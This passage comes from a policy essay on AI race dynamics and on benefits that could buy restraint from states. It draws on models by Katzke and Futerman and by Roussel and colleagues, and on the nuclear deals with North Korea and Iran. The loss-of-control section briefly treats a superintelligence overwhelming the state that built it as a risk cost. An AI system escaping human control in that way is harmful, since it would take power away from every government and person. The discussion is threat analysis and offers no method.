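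### Whether a lead would last

The largest disagreement is over how much being first is worth. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the case that a lead could be decisive. AI systems could copy themselves and improve one another, so superintelligence might follow soon after human-level AI. Some analysts fear that a superintelligent system could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence without gaps, leaving the enemy without a nuclear deterrent.

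Others doubt it. Fearon argues that these methods would be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other writers expect spies to erase any lead. Sceptics add that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before an army can use them.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a new system would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought a sudden leap and could defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. If the gains are gradual, rivals can see them coming and start their own projects, steal the results or attack. They compare slower progress to the Industrial Revolution, when technology spread gradually across borders. In that case, a state could keep up by using the technology well, even if it didn't build the best version.

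Firms have been slow to benefit from AI. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Use is spreading quickly, though. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Slow adoption is weaker evidence about the military payoff than the economic one, since an intelligence agency can use a new hacking tool without waiting for businesses to reorganise.

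Whether a lead lasts affects both the size of the breakout payoff and its growth. Suppose being ahead is worth 10 this year, and this income grows by 50% a year for five years and then stays level:

| Year | Yearly income from being ahead | Value of a six-month lead | Value of a permanent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 548 |
| 1 | 15 | 7.5 | 598 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 11 | 648 |
| 3 | 34 | 17 | 694 |
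| 4 | 51 | 25 | 734 |
| 5 and after | 76 | 38 | 759 |

Paying a party to forgo a six-month lead would cost little today, but the value of that lead grows by 50% a year. A permanent lead is worth more than a hundred times as much today, and its value grows by only 9% in the first year because it already includes later income. People who think a lead is decisive should therefore worry less about growth than about whether anyone could afford the starting price.

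Beliefs can also change faster than any trend. A government that puts the chance of a permanent lead at 1% values a breakout in year 0 at about 10. If a striking demonstration raises its estimate to 10%, that value rises to 59, nearly six times as much, even though the industry's finances haven't changed. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often unreliable. Two governments could easily reach very different estimates from the same evidence.

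### What losing control would cost

A state that broke out might build a system it couldn't control. Katzke and Futerman argue that this risk is greatest when a breakout seems most valuable, because a system that could overwhelm the world's militaries could also overwhelm the state that built it. Building one would require a very fast jump in capability, which would leave little time to develop methods of control, and a race would leave even less. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but argue that anyone who believes a decisive advantage is possible should expect a higher risk than someone who doesn't.

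They add that rivals who believed in the advantage might attack the project before it succeeded, and that the few people who controlled the system could seize power at home.

Once a state counts these costs, they say, it faces a *trust dilemma*. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets 0, so a state should race only if it thinks its rival is more than 89% likely to race. It would need very little payment to hold back, since mutual restraint is already worth far more to it than racing, but it would need inspections.

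They also give an example in which a state still builds a superintelligence. The United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling one it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China builds one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. It builds because a 10% risk is lower than a 20% one. If an agreement with good inspections cut the 20% risk to 5%, the same reasoning would favour holding back.

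Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, show that restraint is only one of several possible outcomes. In their model, winning the race is worth 1 and losing control costs C. A state that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses develops more slowly and avoids this risk, but can still come first. The following thresholds come from their formulas, for a contest in which the winner takes everything and ability largely decides who wins:

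| The state's position | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead (88% likely to win if both do the same) | At any C | C of at least 1.4 |
| Level with its rival | C of at least 1.6 | C of at least 8.9 |
| Behind (12% likely to win if both do the same) | C of at least 3.6 | C of at least 16.4 |

When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses regardless, but the trailing state races because cutting corners is its only good chance of winning. The benefits should therefore go to the trailing state. If it believes C is 1, it needs a benefit worth about 14.5% of the prize to pause alongside the leader. If it believes C is 3, it needs only about 3%. Evidence that superintelligence would be hard to control could remove most of the benefit it would otherwise need, provided the trailing state believed that evidence.

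Roussel and colleagues stress that governments act on the risk they perceive, and think this perception is growing. They cite a 2023 open letter that gathered more than 30,000 signatures for a six-month pause, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit that year, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Two of the paper's contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter and campaigns for a ban. Much of the evidence also concerns public opinion or non-binding promises. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's more recent view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

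They also judge that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, Beijing may see a far smaller breakout payoff than American advocates of racing describe, and an offer based on the American estimate would be larger than necessary. Such an offer might also persuade Chinese leaders that they had undervalued what they were giving up.

The danger of losing control lowers the payoff less for a modest breakout than for a large one. A government that secretly built a system a few months ahead of a paused frontier, for use in cyberattacks, could reasonably expect to keep control of it. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore applies mainly to the largest breakouts, and an agreement would still have to make smaller ones unattractive.

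### Signs of a change in the growth rate

A payer can watch several things that move with the payoff:

| What to watch | Suggests acceleration | Suggests steady growth | Suggests levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research productivity gained per point on Epoch's index | About 15% or more | Stays near 9% | Falls, as chips or data run short |
| Best score on Epoch's index | Gains well above 15 points a year | Gains of 14 to 15 | Gains back at 6 to 8 |
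| Doubling time of METR's horizons | Well under four months | Four to five months | Seven months or more |
| AI companies' revenue | Growth rate rising | Growth rate constant | Growth rate falling for several quarters |
| Effects that firms report | Large gains in many industries | Gains spreading slowly | Few gains despite wide use |
| Time rivals need to match the best system | Getting longer | Unchanged | Getting shorter |

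The last row matters because a lead that rivals can't close becomes more valuable as it widens. The thresholds in the first row depend on the estimate of algorithmic progress, so whoever provides the benefits would need developers to publish better data on how much computation their models take.

In late 2026 the signs were mixed. The index was still rising at its usual pace in Epoch's figures, and the gain in research productivity seemed to be growing, but Anthropic's revenue growth had dropped sharply in one quarter and then held steady in October.

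Levelling off could be more dangerous for an agreement than acceleration, because a state waiting for a larger payoff would no longer have a reason to stay. The payer would learn of the slowdown late. Anthropic published its third-quarter results on November 2, about a month after the quarter ended, and a payer would need at least one more quarter to tell a pause in growth from its end. If the agreement reviewed its benefits only once a year, the restrained state could leave before the next review.

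## What nuclear bargains show about deferred benefits and holding out

For decades, the United States has offered reactors, fuel, military protection and sanctions relief to governments that might otherwise build nuclear weapons. Some of these governments agreed only when their programmes were far advanced, and some never received everything they were promised. Both patterns matter to anyone offering benefits in exchange for AI restraint. A state that expects better offers as its capabilities improve has a reason to keep building, and a state that has seen earlier promises fail has a reason to discount new ones.

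### Holding out for a better deal

Bas and Coe study the first problem in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), which models a state pursuing nuclear weapons and a rival that wants to stop it. The two can reach a deal only if they would otherwise end up in a damaging conflict, because avoiding the damage gives them something to share. Deals are most likely early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the rival believes the programme is close to success, and less likely in between.

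When a state is seeking a bomb, its rival enforces an early deal by threatening sanctions and a late one by threatening immediate conflict. Between these stages, the state is probably too close to a bomb for sanctions to deter it, but not close enough for its rival to fight. A late deal has to be more generous, despite the harsher threat, because the state is giving up a bomb it could soon have. If the state expects this better deal later, it refuses an early one and continues its programme.

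Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, develops an earlier version of his model with Bas. It leaves out sanctions, but its formulas show why the size of the benefit matters. Each year the two sides divide something worth 1. Suppose the rival would win a war with probability 0.9 today and 0.7 once the state has a bomb, and a war costs each side 0.05 a year. Fighting now gives the rival 0.85 a year and the state 0.05. Avoiding war saves the other 0.1, so a rival that would otherwise fight will give the state up to 0.15 a year.

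Write λ for the chance that the programme produces a bomb in a given year, τ for the chance that inspectors catch secret work that year, and s for the fall in the rival's chance of winning once the state has a bomb (0.2 here). Let m be the part of the state's yearly benefit that exceeds what it would get from a war. A state that cheats gains s if it succeeds, and it gives up m if it either succeeds or gets caught. When the rival's threat of war is believable, the state complies if

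(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × m ≥ λs.

The table applies the model to this example, with a 50% chance of catching secret work and a discount factor of 0.9:

| Yearly chance of getting a bomb | What the rival does without a deal | Yearly benefit the state needs | Most the rival will pay | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Lets the programme continue | 0.142 | 0.118 | No |
| 20% | Goes to war | 0.117 | 0.150 | Yes |
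| 30% | Goes to war | 0.142 | 0.150 | Yes |
| 40% | Goes to war | 0.164 | 0.150 | No |

When cheating has a 10% chance of success, a benefit of 0.142 would stop the programme and leave the rival slightly better off than a war would. But the rival does even better by waiting, since the bomb may be years away and the rival can bargain hard in the meantime. When the chance is 40%, cheating is so likely to succeed that the state needs a benefit larger than what the rival saves by not fighting.

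Coe keeps the effect of the bomb constant, but the same formulas give an idea of what happens if it grows. If the programme has a 25% chance of success each year, a deal is possible only while the bomb would cut the rival's chance of winning by between 17 and 25 percentage points. Below that range the rival wouldn't fight to prevent the bomb, and above it the state needs more than the rival will pay. An effect that grew by 20% a year would pass through the range in about 2.2 years. If inspectors had an 80% chance of catching secret work instead of 50%, the upper limit would rise to 34 points and the deal would be possible for about 3.9 years. (Both figures treat each year's level as permanent. Two governments that foresaw the growth would act sooner.)

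The example also shows how a late deal undermines an early one. At a 25% chance of success, a war gives the state 0.05 a year and a late deal gives it at least 0.13. If the rival can enforce an early deal only by threatening an eventual war, a state that expects the late deal instead has much less to fear from cheating. The rival would offer the late deal because it would keep up to 0.87 a year, compared with 0.85 from fighting.

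Coe suggests one reason why a rival might still fight. The United States deals with several potential nuclear states, and if it rewards one for cheating, the others will expect the same. But if it fights, its government would have to explain to its citizens why it went to war when a peaceful settlement was available.

Bas and Coe tested their 2018 predictions against the history of deals over nuclear programmes and report that the record supports them. That record is thin, though. Coe pointed out in 2012 that few states have run weapons programmes and that much of what happens in each depends on luck, including when it makes progress and when a rival discovers it. He also criticised studies for counting each year of a programme as a separate observation, which makes patterns look stronger than they are.

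### Volpe's sweet spot

A state can threaten to build a bomb once it can make the material for one, by enriching uranium or reprocessing used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) studies when this capacity, known as *nuclear latency*, wins the most concessions. The state has to convince the other side that it will build the bomb if it gets nothing and that it won't if it gets what it wants. Each step towards a bomb makes the threat more believable but makes the promise not to build one less believable.

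He finds that the best time for a state to bargain is when it first becomes able to produce this material. South Korea, Japan and North Korea fit the pattern, despite their different governments and relations with Washington. In the 1960s, Japan used the prospect of an unrestricted civilian nuclear programme to press for the return of Okinawa, which the United States had governed since the Second World War. Japan got the island back in 1972.

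Volpe (2015) argues in *Proliferation Persuasion* that the returns then diminish because the state has to accept more intrusive limits to make its promise credible, and because a mature programme gains momentum that makes it harder to stop. He contrasts North Korea's willingness to make a promise in 1994 with its reluctance to disable its programme in 2007, a year after its first nuclear test. The offer was also smaller in 2007, when negotiators promised aid worth up to a million tons of heavy fuel oil (two years' supply under the 1994 deal) and no reactors.

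Volpe's finding can be reconciled with Bas and Coe's because the two measure different things. Bas and Coe look at how generous a deal has to be before a state accepts it. Volpe looks at what the state gains after subtracting the burden of inspections, dismantling and other steps that make its promise believable. A state nearing a bomb can require a more generous deal and still gain less overall, because it has to give up more to receive the benefits. A state that has just learned to produce bomb material may also count as fairly late in Bas and Coe's terms. In the 2012 model, too, a programme can come so close to success that no deal is possible.

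Neither theory suggests that threatening to build a bomb is an easy way to win concessions. In a later article for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Volpe says the successes are exceptions in a longer record of failure, and that many leaders faced damaging international backlash instead.

### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

In 1994 North Korea had enough plutonium for a couple of bombs and had announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Inkstick recounts that the United States considered an attack until former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and got the two sides talking. In October they signed the *Agreed Framework*, which froze North Korea's plutonium programme in return for energy and better relations. Farago writes in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*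 that North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-il, accepted it against his military's advice.

The text set out a sequence of steps, and both sides put their largest ones at the end:

| Promise | When it was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its reactors and reprocessing plant | Within a month | Kept until December 2002 |
| The United States arranges up to 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year | First delivery within three months | Deliveries continued, often late, until late 2002 |
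| Both sides lower barriers to trade | Within three months | Washington took small steps in 1995 and larger ones in 2000 |
| A US-led group builds two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material | Target date of 2003 | Workers poured the first concrete in August 2002 and never finished |
| North Korea lets inspectors settle how much plutonium it had made | Before delivery of key reactor parts | Never came due |
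| North Korea dismantles its old reactors | When the new ones are complete | Never came due |

North Korea's old reactors were frozen but intact, so it could restart them if the promised benefits didn't arrive. It also still had thousands of used fuel rods that contained plutonium. The United States therefore got only a pause in the plutonium programme.

The agreement collapsed within months of October 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium-enrichment programme. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in November, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

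Who broke the Agreed Framework is still in dispute. Lawrence describes the conventional view, in which Washington tried for 25 years to coerce or bribe a regime whose determination never wavered. Many American analysts dismissed the agreement as appeasement that was bound to fail, and Lawrence says this verdict has shaped policy towards North Korea and Iran. Inkstick blames the slow progress on North Korea's behaviour and Republican opposition in Congress, and says the incoming Bush administration was more interested in missiles and human rights than in strengthening the deal.

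The dates fit both explanations. The Republicans won control of Congress a few weeks after the signing, and the reactors were years behind schedule by the late 1990s. By then, North Korea was apparently also acquiring enrichment technology. A country that meant to comply all along had no need for a second, hidden route to a bomb, but North Korea may have been insuring itself against partners who were already late in delivering the reactors. The regime's records, which might settle the question, remain closed.

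A rising breakout payoff explains less of what happened in North Korea than the more visible change in benefits. The freeze kept the plutonium programme from growing, although enrichment may have improved North Korea's prospects of getting a bomb, and the more hostile American policy after 2001 may have made a bomb look more valuable. Volpe writes that the regime's survival briefly depended on the energy it received under the agreement, which suggests that the fuel oil mattered less once the worst of the crisis had passed. The reactors were meant to replace the fuel oil as the main reason to comply, but they had not been delivered.

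### Iran holds out

Iran's enrichment programme became public in 2002, and in 2004 Iran suspended enrichment under a deal with three European governments. It also agreed to negotiate a longer-term deal with "objective guarantees" that its programme was peaceful. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026), the Europeans took this to mean that Iran would give up enrichment permanently. Iran regarded enrichment as its right, and the deal collapsed in 2005.

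Over the next decade Iran installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, which Iran, the United States and five other powers agreed in July 2015, let Iran keep about 5,000 of them running. *Timing Bombs and the Temporal Dynamics of Iranian Nuclear Security* describes how the Obama administration had shifted from never allowing enrichment to allowing it on a managed timetable.

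By waiting, Iran got better terms on the issue that sank the 2004 deal, as Bas and Coe would predict, but it endured years of sanctions on its oil and banks to get them. Volpe, who finished his study as the negotiations were ending, treats Iran as a country with an advanced programme that could still reassure its opponents if it made large sacrifices upfront for modest rewards. That seems a fair description of what followed.

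To get sanctions relief, Iran first had to remove about two thirds of its centrifuges, ship most of its enriched uranium to Russia and fill the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed these steps on 16 January 2016, and the United States and the European Union lifted their main nuclear sanctions the same day. Iran's oil exports recovered, though many Western banks stayed away because other American sanctions remained in force. Iran received the relief year by year as long as it complied, rather than as a large payment at the end.

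The limits, on the other hand, were set to expire in stages. Some restrictions on advanced centrifuges were due to ease after about eight years, the cap on the number of working centrifuges after ten, and the caps on the stockpile and its enrichment level after 15. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *How Does the Iran Deal Measure Up?* criticized this schedule because an earlier outline had promised ten years before any of the limits lapsed.

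The negotiators measured progress by *breakout time*, the time Iran would need to make enough nuclear material for one bomb. The deal raised it from two or three months to about a year. President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about 13 years. Sanctions relief would stay roughly constant while a breakout became easier each year, so the compliance condition might well have failed in the 2030s. Supporters hoped that by then trade would have changed Iran's interests or a new agreement would have replaced the old one.

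Nobody found out who was right, because President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. CNAS (2019), an American security think tank, points out that he did so despite evidence that Iran was still complying. His administration argued that the deal would still let Iran get a bomb eventually. A payer that expects its position to deteriorate can prefer to act early, which is the logic behind Powell's condition. But the first of the main limits would not expire for more than five years, so the shift expected in any single year was small. Trump also objected to Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups, which the deal did not cover.

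### After the American withdrawal

Iran kept within the limits for about another year while the European governments tried, with little success, to make up for the lost trade. It then exceeded the limits in steps, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% that weapons designers prefer. Iran may have wanted leverage for a better deal or to be closer to a bomb, and Bas and Coe's theory allows for both at once.

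Bas and Coe also studied what happens without a deal. The rival watches the programme and attacks when a bomb seems imminent. It may attack by mistake because it can't see how far the programme has got. In June 2025, when Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran wasn't building a weapon, but Israel argued that Iran was too close to a bomb to wait. In September, the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted came back into force.

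By June 2026, more than 20 years after the first deal, Washington and Tehran were still arguing about the enrichment clause. They had agreed on a memorandum that committed them "to discuss the issue of enrichment" and aimed for a final agreement within 60 days. The Carnegie Endowment considers the memorandum as vague about the future as the 2004 deal, and no more likely to lead to a long suspension.

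The United States' decision to stop providing sanctions relief explains the collapse of the 2015 deal better than anything Iran did before 2019, but it doesn't settle whether the deal would otherwise have lasted. Critics can point to the expiring limits, and defenders to the three years in which inspectors found Iran in compliance. But as in the waiting examples, a few years of compliance are weak evidence of what Iran planned to do once the limits lapsed.

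### Whether the payer will deliver

Neither agreement was a treaty approved by the US Senate, and in both cases a Republican president inherited a promise that many in his party had opposed from the start. A payer's compliance condition depends on how much it values the restraint, and an election can change that value abruptly. In *The End of Inhibition?*, Bell et al. (2023) list domestic consensus as one reason American nonproliferation policy has worked, because it made American commitments credible over the long term and kept policies in place across administrations.

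CNAS argues that sanctions will remain useful against nuclear programmes only if states that show restraint receive the benefits. It proposes, among other remedies, that Congress and the president consult more closely during negotiations, so that both political parties have a stake in the deal. This would slow negotiations and wouldn't win over a party that intends to reject any deal. Even so, the opposition party in the country promising deferred benefits would probably be a better guide to whether they will arrive than the government that signs the agreement.

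Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, describes a related weakness in threats. He cites counts in which American threats succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time, and he thinks analysts pay too little attention to whether the target expects relief if it gives in. He describes an *assurance dilemma*, in which steps that make a threat more credible also make the promise to withhold punishment less credible.

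A target may expect punishment even if it complies, because the other side may have further demands, another government may impose its own penalties, or a concession may reveal something that invites new threats. Pauly recommends separating the demands, so that a concession on one issue brings relief on that issue, and showing that potential spoilers are under control. The 2015 Iran deal separated nuclear sanctions from other sanctions, but the next US administration reimposed the nuclear sanctions in 2018.

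Some benefits have been more durable. Volpe argues that Japan kept its promise partly because its governing coalitions came to depend on staying non-nuclear for their political survival, and he advises Washington to lock in such promises by continuing to protect its allies militarily. A benefit that the provider has its own reasons to give, as the United States had for defending Japan, is less likely to disappear after an election than one given only in exchange for restraint.

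### How far the comparison reaches

Making a nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh, and only a few dozen states have ever built the plants that produce them. Both sides in the Iran negotiations could therefore calculate breakout time from the number of centrifuges and the size of the stockpile. AI chips are the nearest equivalent, and inspectors can count the ones they find. But better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a given system needs, and a stolen model fits on a few storage drives. Nuclear inspection was also imperfect, and Iran's main enrichment site and North Korea's centrifuges both stayed hidden for years.

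The value of a bomb also stays fairly steady, rather than doubling every few months. One that Iran finished in 2015 would have protected it about as well as one finished in 2005. The payoff from breaking out rose mainly because the state got closer to having a bomb, and it rose slowly. By the early 2010s, only three of the ten dedicated weapons projects launched since 1970 had succeeded, and those three took about 17 years on average. Every project launched before 1970 had succeeded, in about seven years on average. AI companies' revenue, by contrast, has recently tripled in a year. The two nuclear deals therefore failed even though the temptation to break out was fairly steady, and no nuclear bargain has had to keep pace with a temptation that grows as fast as it might in AI, judging by the AI figures.

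In an AI agreement, the temptation to break out may outgrow the benefits sooner than it did for Iran. But the benefits can also grow in a way that fuel oil couldn't, because they could include access to steadily better AI. The nuclear cases provide no evidence about indexed benefits, since neither deal included them.

A state that gave up the bomb could keep nuclear power, and the Agreed Framework included a promise to build reactors. But the same AI systems serve both businesses and armies, so a restrained state would lose commercial income as well as military strength. It would need a benefit large enough to make up for both losses. This may be less of a problem under Plan A or Forethought's proposal, which would give restrained states access to models that others had built.

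Few states could reach the AI frontier, which makes an agreement easier to negotiate and monitor. But Coe's reason for upholding early deals depends on an audience of other states that might copy a cheater. If the only serious candidates are the United States and China, that audience is small, and a reputation for punishing cheats or delivering benefits on time is worth less.

The United States and China are also much closer to equals than the United States and North Korea were. Coe assumes a stronger rival that already has the bomb and can therefore threaten war to enforce a deal. Washington could not plausibly threaten to bomb Chinese data centres over a missed inspection without risking nuclear war. Bas and Coe's condition, that the alternative to a deal must be a damaging conflict, might still hold in a different form. Two governments that feared an uncontrolled race would gain by avoiding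 one, even if neither threatened the other.
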